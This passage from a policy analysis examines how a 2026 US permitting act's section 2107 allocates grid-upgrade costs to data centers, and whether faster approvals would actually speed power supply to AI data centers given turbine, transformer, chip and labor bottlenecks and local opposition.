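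Many states have their own rules for large loads, and the details vary widely. Special rates for these customers have spread quickly since early 2025 and increasingly rely on upfront payments and exit fees (Martucci 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). Florida requires its utility commission to set such rates, while Alabama's commission reviews each contract separately, according to MultiState. California lawmakers announced a package in August that would add protection against stranded costs, the costs of equipment that a departing customer no longer pays for, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

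These state rules and section 2107 can work together. A yearly transmission charge protects other customers only while the data center pays it. If the data center closes after five years, an exit fee can cover the remaining cost of the upgrade, which might otherwise stay on other customers' bills for decades.

### A data center that needs $500 million of upgrades

A hypothetical region has a peak demand of 20 gigawatts and a transmission system that costs $1 billion a year. Connecting a new 1-gigawatt data center requires $500 million of upgrades. This example assumes that financing, taxes and maintenance on the upgrades cost 12 percent of their price, or $60 million, a year, and that customers normally share costs in proportion to their peak demand.

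| Rule | Data center pays each year | Other customers pay each year | Change for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares all costs | $50.5 million | $1,009.5 million | $9.5 million more |
| Data center pays the larger of its average share and the upgrade cost | $60 million | $1,000 million | None |
| Data center pays for the upgrades and a share of the existing network | $107.6 million | $952.4 million | $47.6 million less |

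The first row shows how utilities have often spread such costs. The second follows a narrow reading of FERC's 1994 pricing policy, which lets a utility charge for a customer's share of the network or for the upgrades, but not both. An article in Utility Dive argued that a data center needs both the whole network and the upgrades and should therefore pay fully for both, as in the third row. The third row also matches the R Street Institute's description of the September version of section 2107.

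If the region has 4 million households and they bear half of the other customers' costs, each pays about $1.20 more a year under the first rule and $6 less under the third.

*Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that new demand doesn't always raise other customers' bills, even without the Act. If the upgrades cost only $100 million, the first rule would save other customers about $36 million a year, because the data center would help pay for lines that already exist. Under that rule, other customers in this region lose money only if the upgrades cost more than about $417 million.

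The third rule has its own fairness problem, which helps explain R Street's objection. A car factory with the same demand and the same upgrades could still pay $50.5 million, less than half as much as the data center. Supporters can answer that data centers are much larger than other customers and are arriving much faster, but that would justify charging every very large load this way.

### Costs the rule may miss

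The example assumes it is clear which upgrades the data center caused. Paullin (2026), in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, reported that this is fairly easy to determine for a new substation next door but much harder for a regional line that also serves a growing city. Planners may also build for data centers that never arrive, leaving no one to bill. For this reason, the Maryland complaint asked FERC to remove speculative projects from demand forecasts. The economist Severin Borenstein warned in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) that "pay your own way" isn't as simple as it sounds.

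Wholesale prices are a bigger gap. When demand grows faster than supply, power prices rise for every customer, and a data center that pays for its own electricity doesn't compensate the others for the increase. If the new data center raised the price of capacity, which is what plants are paid to be available, by $20 per megawatt per day, the other customers in the example would pay $146 million more a year, three times what the Act saves them on transmission.

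This has already happened in PJM, where the independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three capacity auctions held in 2024 and 2025 to data centers, including some that hadn't been built. Those auctions covered three years in one region, whereas the extra $35 billion that Goggin and colleagues expect from section 2107 covers a decade and most of the country.

Natural gas is another gap. In *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, Kircher and Cha (2026) point out that section 2107 covers only electricity, so households that heat with gas could help pay for pipelines to data centers and also pay higher gas prices.

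Supporters reply that adding supply is the way to lower wholesale prices. The Senate committee's fact sheet makes this case for new lines, faster connections and virtual power plants. It's a good answer for the 2030s, but most of the new supply will come online after many of the data centers do. States can act sooner by requiring data centers to bring new power plants or use less electricity at peak times, though not every state will do so.

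### Would full charges slow data centers down?

The cost of grid upgrades probably won't deter companies from building data centers. A 1-gigawatt AI data center can cost $40 billion or more, mostly for chips, so $500 million of grid upgrades adds little more than 1 percent. If $30 billion of chips become outdated in five years, they lose about $500 million of value a month. A company would therefore gladly pay for all the upgrades to start a few months earlier.

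Paying in full could speed up some connections. Regulators have less reason to oppose a project that lowers other customers' bills, and utilities can order equipment sooner if someone has agreed to pay for it. Higher charges and deposits also discourage developers from asking several utilities for power when they plan to build only one data center. Fewer speculative requests would shorten the wait for everyone else. Dajani (2026), in *Data Center Power Under BAAJA*, advises developers that a project's contribution to the system may matter more than an early place in the queue.

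The risk of delay is greatest in the first year or two, while FERC writes the rule and companies argue about who counts as a data center. Some companies may avoid the charges by building data centers off the grid. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered data center in West Texas with no grid connection. The charges mostly wouldn't apply in Texas, which suggests that companies build off the grid mainly because they can't get power from it soon enough. Pomerantz wants governments to offer faster connections to data centers that pay in ways that benefit everyone.

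*Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents fear the Act will accelerate the data center boom. They are probably right that section 2107 won't hold the industry back. But any gain in speed will be modest, because money doesn't shorten the wait for a large transformer, which can be two to four years.

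## Whether faster approvals bring electricity to AI data centers sooner

Faster approvals bring electricity to AI data centers sooner only if developers are waiting for those approvals. Most of the Act's text isn't about data centers, but *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) called it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Many opponents of the Act agreed that it would speed up data centers and criticized it for that. Both sides may be too quick to assume that developers are waiting for approvals.

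### How much electricity data centers use

US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, 4.7% of the national total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. One terawatt-hour would supply about 95,000 American homes for a year. The report projects that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the national total. AI servers would account for 55% of that 649 TWh, not counting the power needed to cool them.

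The laboratory starts from shipments of servers and AI chips, estimates how much electricity each machine uses in a year, and adds the electricity used by cooling and other equipment. Its full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh. Much of the uncertainty is about how heavily the chips will be used. If the number of chips stays the same but servers that answer users' questions are busier than expected and draw more power when idle, the total rises to 782 TWh.

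Other forecasts differ widely. In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecasts that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than its previous one. Smith and colleagues put that range at roughly 390 to 800 TWh. They also cite a 2025 forecast of about 430 TWh from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

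Estimates of US data center electricity use differ even for 2025. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, put it at nearly 313 TWh, Canary Media reported, while the laboratory's central case implies about 234 TWh.

The IEA expects data centers to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate a third, because they use a North American Electric Reliability Corporation forecast in which other customers' demand also grows quickly.

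Data centers need larger grid connections than their yearly electricity use suggests. Using 649 TWh in a year works out to an average of 74 gigawatts, but data centers use about half of the capacity they connect, partly because they need a lot of backup. On that assumption, Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers would need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030, which means adding about 17 gigawatts a year.

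The laboratory didn't model a shortage of grid power, so its forecast is closer to what data centers would use if they could get enough electricity. If they can't, some of the chips will be installed later or in other countries.

### Why the slowest step matters

A developer can build a data center in one to two years, but the equipment that powers it often takes longer. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) gives average delivery times of two to three years for transformers and says a gas turbine could take around five. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. These are worldwide figures, and the wait for any one project can be much shorter or longer.

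If a developer works on several steps at the same time, the project has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose the turbine for an on-site power plant takes 60 months to arrive, the state air permit takes 12 months, and federal approval of a gas pipeline takes 24. Cutting the pipeline approval to 12 months would not get the plant running sooner, because the turbine would still arrive in month 60.

If the turbine took only 18 months, the same change would save six months, because the developer would then be waiting for the turbine instead of the pipeline approval. A faster approval can therefore save no more than the difference between the original approval time and the time the next-slowest step takes.

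This assumes that the developer starts everything at once, which is risky. A turbine order requires a large deposit, and a lender may not release the money until the project has its permits. In that case the wait for the turbine starts only after approval, so each month cut from the approval process shortens the whole project by a month. The Act's protection of permits and its shorter deadline for lawsuits could also make lenders willing to fund equipment earlier, which may help some projects more than the faster reviews do.

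Approving one power plant faster doesn't necessarily increase the country's total electricity supply. If factories can make only enough turbines for 50 plants a year, a developer who gets a permit early may take a turbine that another developer would have used.

### Four ways to power a data center

A hypothetical company starts work in early 2027 on a 1-gigawatt data center and considers four sources of power. The table combines the IEA's delivery times with the evidence on reviews, grid connections and new lines from earlier sections. The time savings are rough estimates and depend on agencies applying the Act as Congress intended.

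| Source of power | Slowest step | What the Act speeds up | Saving on that step | Saving on the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas turbines | Turbine delivery, about 5 years | Approval of a gas pipeline | Up to a year | None, unless the company already has turbines |
| Grid-connected gas plant | Turbine delivery, about 5 years | Connection studies and pipeline approval | Up to a year each | None, unless the company already has turbines |
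| Solar with batteries on private land | Grid connection, often 4 years or more | Connection studies | Up to a year | Up to a year |
| Interregional line across federal land | State and federal approvals, about 7 years | Both sets of approvals | 3 to 4 years at best | 3 to 4 years at best |

In the first case, a large turbine ordered in 2027 arrives around 2032. The Clean Air Act gives a state one year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution, so the air permit should be ready long before the turbine arrives. The pipeline should be ready too, with or without the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

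But some companies reserved turbines years ago, and others buy smaller engines that may arrive sooner. For them, connecting to a gas pipeline can be the slowest step. If the turbines arrive in 18 months and the pipeline connection takes 30 months, the Act could get the plant running up to a year earlier. The gain would be smaller in states such as Texas, where many pipelines stay within the state and don't need FERC's approval.

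The grid-connected gas plant needs the same turbines, plus an agreement to connect to the grid. A faster connection study doesn't help if the plant is still waiting for a turbine. But nearly all the large gas plants that can open before 2031 already have their turbines on order, because a turbine ordered now would arrive too late. Those plants are the most likely to be waiting for a pipeline or a grid connection, so the Act could help gas plants more in the next few years than the five-year wait for turbines suggests.

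A solar farm usually needs no long federal review. It needs county zoning approval, transformers and a grid connection, and the Act speeds up only the connection. Automating the connection studies could save up to a year, as long as the utility doesn't need several years to build the grid upgrades. The project also can't go ahead if the county refuses zoning approval.

A solar farm in a good location also produces only about a quarter of its full capacity on average, so the company would need roughly 4 gigawatts of panels to match what a 1-gigawatt data center uses around the clock. Batteries can store noon power for use at midnight but usually can't cover a cloudy week, so the data center would also rely on other plants on the grid.

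The interregional line is the only case where approvals are clearly the slowest step, and it is also where the Act saves the most time. But even on an optimistic schedule, a line proposed now wouldn't carry power until about 2033, which is too late for a company that wants its data center running in 2029.

The Act can speed up the data center itself if it is on federal land, because leasing the land usually requires a NEPA review. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers and power plants. Writing for a group that opposes the bill, Groetzinger (2026) argued in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* that the bill's supporters had conceded it can speed up data centers on public land. For these projects the review could well take longer than construction. But most data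 centers are on private land, where the main approvals come from local and state governments.

### Turbines, transformers, chips and workers

The wait for gas turbines grew because demand rose much faster than factories could expand. The IEA reports that orders increased by 70% in 2025. Federal permitting reform cannot shorten the wait directly, but developers who are more confident of getting permits might place firmer orders, which could persuade manufacturers to build more capacity.

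Transformers raise a similar problem for every source of power. Solar farms, gas plants, data centers and the substations that connect them all need transformers. If the Act gets more power lines and plants started at once, it will increase competition for transformers.

The same is true of workers. The IEA describes a severe worldwide shortage of power engineers, site technicians and other skilled labor, including in transformer manufacturing. Training a new electrician takes several years, and data center construction needs some of the same electricians as the substations that will supply the data centers.

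Until about the end of 2027, a shortage of computer memory may limit AI data centers as much as power does. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and the IEA cites analysts who think current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year worldwide. A new chip factory takes about two years to start up. Getting electricity six months earlier doesn't much help a company that can't get enough chips to fill its data center.

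Money could also become a limit on data center construction. In early 2026 the largest data center companies planned to spend $715 billion that year, 75% more than the year before and nearly all the cash their businesses generate. They will have to borrow more if spending keeps growing, so a fall in investor confidence could slow construction even where power is available.

The grid's importance relative to these other limits is hard to measure. In 2025 the IEA estimated that overloaded grids might delay as many as one in five planned data centers, according to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*, which implies that most projects would avoid such delays. The estimate covers the whole world and predates the sharp rise in US forecasts, so the American share may now be higher.

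### Power plants built at the data center

Many developers have decided not to wait for the grid. In early 2026, the research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned US data centers would get power from plants on their own sites, mostly gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Some would use these plants permanently, while others would use them until a grid connection is ready and then keep them for backup.

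The best-known example of temporary on-site power is at the Memphis data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI used more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines there in 2024 and 2025, which let it start computing well before the grid could supply the site. It cut back on the turbines when a 150-megawatt grid connection and 150 megawatts of batteries came online. The IEA calls the project the largest data center so far to rely mainly on on-site generation.

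A permanent on-site plant is harder to build because data center operators typically want power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. Ten 100-megawatt turbines have just enough capacity to supply a 1-gigawatt data center, but if each one works 95% of the time, all ten will work at once only about 60% of the time.

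If turbines break down independently, the company needs about 16 of them to reach 99.999%. This fits the IEA's estimate that a 1-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts or more of on-site capacity. But an interruption on a single gas pipeline could shut down every turbine at once, so the company may also need to store fuel or buy diesel generators.

Customers on the grid share backup power plants. A data center that leaves the grid has to buy its own backup generators, which raises its costs and uses up scarce turbines. If turbine delivery is the slowest step, a large move to on-site power could reduce how many data centers the available turbines can supply.

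Most of the proposed on-site plants are also far from finished. The IEA tracked 50 gigawatts of them with satellite images and found that in February 2026, developers hadn't started construction on three-quarters of that capacity. Only about 5% was complete or nearly so, and that share hadn't grown in a year. In its summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster at a large scale.

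On-site plants that don't connect to the grid avoid the interconnection queue, and those on private land rarely need a long federal review. The Act therefore helps on-site plants mainly by making pipeline expansions easier. It could also help by protecting their permits under a later president. But if the Act makes grid connections faster, it will weaken the main reason for building on-site plants.

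### Air permits and local opposition

State and local officials can still delay an on-site gas plant over air pollution. In Memphis, the county health department issued an air permit for 15 of xAI's turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived. The company had argued that it didn't need a permit for temporary turbines. If xAI had waited for the permit, that would have been the slowest step. The Act leaves these state and local permits largely unchanged.

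Local opposition has become a larger obstacle to data centers. In Heatmap News polling cited in *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Opposition blocked or delayed projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, according to figures from the tracking project Data Center Watch cited in S&P Global (2026). The lasting effect on the industry is probably smaller than that total, because some of the projects were only delayed and a developer blocked in one county may build in another.

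Over the past year, Heatmap News followed fights over data centers in hundreds of towns. Edwards reports that data centers also became a significant issue in races and ballot measures around the country in the November 2026 midterms. Residents worried about electricity bills, water use and noise.

A local refusal matters more to a data center on private land than anything in NEPA. The Act doesn't override local zoning, but Blum notes that it creates a program offering local governments technical advice on data centers. That advice could help a town negotiate a deal with a developer, but it could also help the town find good reasons to refuse.

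The Act may reduce one common complaint about data centers by making them pay more of the grid's costs. It does nothing about noise and little about water or pollution from on-site turbines.

### What AI companies wanted

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argued for faster approvals in a 2025 policy paper. It wrote that data centers, power plants and transmission lines faced "yearslong delays from lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes." It also asked for more investment to reduce supply chain risks, so it didn't treat permits as the only problem. The paper supports the Act's general idea but isn't an endorsement of its text, which the senators hadn't yet written.

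In September 2025, a coalition that wanted faster permitting wrote to Congress that reform would let technology companies "build the data centers needed to lead in artificial intelligence." Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, calls the signers front groups for the data center industry and says the bill met all their demands: the main provisions of the SPEED Act, limits on states' water certifications, and faster approval of transmission lines, with the customers who benefit paying for them.

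The overlap between the Act and the letter doesn't show that Congress wrote the Act mainly for AI companies. Johnson is right that the Act covers all three subjects, but oil companies, wind developers and manufacturers had asked for many of the same things. The Act also makes data centers pay more for transmission than other large customers do, which the data center industry had little reason to want.

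Geman's account of who lobbied for the bill names renewables developers, manufacturers, the oil and gas industry and unions, but not AI companies. That list may be incomplete. An open endorsement from AI companies might also have hurt the bill, because its opponents had planned to tie it to data centers within hours of its release, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap News cites. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives that includes leaders of large technology companies, did applaud the bill when it passed.

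### Until 2028

Some supporters of permitting reform called it essential for AI. Before the Act, Mike Sommers, head of the American Petroleum Institute, told Fox News that a permitting bill was the "first key" to building the energy supply AI needs. Others argue that the Act comes too late and doesn't address the real limits, such as turbine supply and local opposition. Some of the bill's own supporters went further and said it wouldn't help data centers at all, which Heatmap News said was untrue.

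Faster approvals will probably do little to bring electricity to data centers before 2028. A data center that opens by then is probably already under construction or has a plan for its power, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) will spend much of the time until then writing rules to carry out the Act. A shortage of memory chips, which also limits new data centers, is likely to last through most of 2027. Some of the new power will come from projects that don't depend on the Act, such as the reopening of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output of about 835 megawatts, and the owner hopes to restart it in 2027.

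The Act can still help a few projects in this period. It could prevent another stop-work order against a nearly complete wind farm, speed up a pipeline to a gas plant that already has turbines, or shorten the review of a data center on federal land. These effects could matter a great deal to the companies involved without changing the national total much.

### From 2028 to 2032

The two views differ less in this period. Automated connection studies should be in use, sensors could let existing lines carry more power, and some pipeline expansions could be finished. These changes address causes of delay. The first two have little to do with environmental review, so we can learn little about how much they will help from the argument over NEPA.

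The gains look modest compared with the demand, however. If the Act led 15 gigawatts of solar farms to start running a year earlier, they would produce about 33 TWh in that extra year, or 5% of what Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use in 2030. Other customers would use much of that power. The direct gain would last only that year, because the same solar farms would have been running afterward anyway.

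Turbines ordered in 2027 will arrive near the end of this period, so the number of new gas plants will depend heavily on orders companies have already placed and on how quickly manufacturers expand. If manufacturers catch up with orders sooner than expected, the Act's help with pipelines and connections will become more valuable.

Local opposition could make faster approvals matter less or more. If many more counties refuse data centers, demand for power will grow more slowly and move to places that still allow them. Some of those places will have weak grids, which would make connections and new lines more important.

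### After 2032

The case for the Act is strongest for the 2030s. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centers to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, about 20% of the country's power. Small on-site plants and better wires could not plausibly cover that much growth cheaply. Long-distance lines would let data centers draw power from a much larger area.

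The IEA expects equipment shortages to ease after 2030, and companies can train electricians and build factories in less time than it now takes to approve a long power line. As these delays shrink, federal and state approvals will become the slowest step for more projects. Permitting reform could then save time on projects it can't help today. The IEA recommends faster permitting, better management of connection queues, and more flexible demand from data centers.

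But nobody can forecast demand that far ahead with much confidence. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 was only 106 gigawatts seven months earlier, and it has grown about two and a half times in 15 months. It could fall just as sharply if AI companies run short of money or chips become much more efficient. In that case, a transmission line could serve homes and factories instead, but an on-site gas plant with no grid connection would be much harder to reuse.
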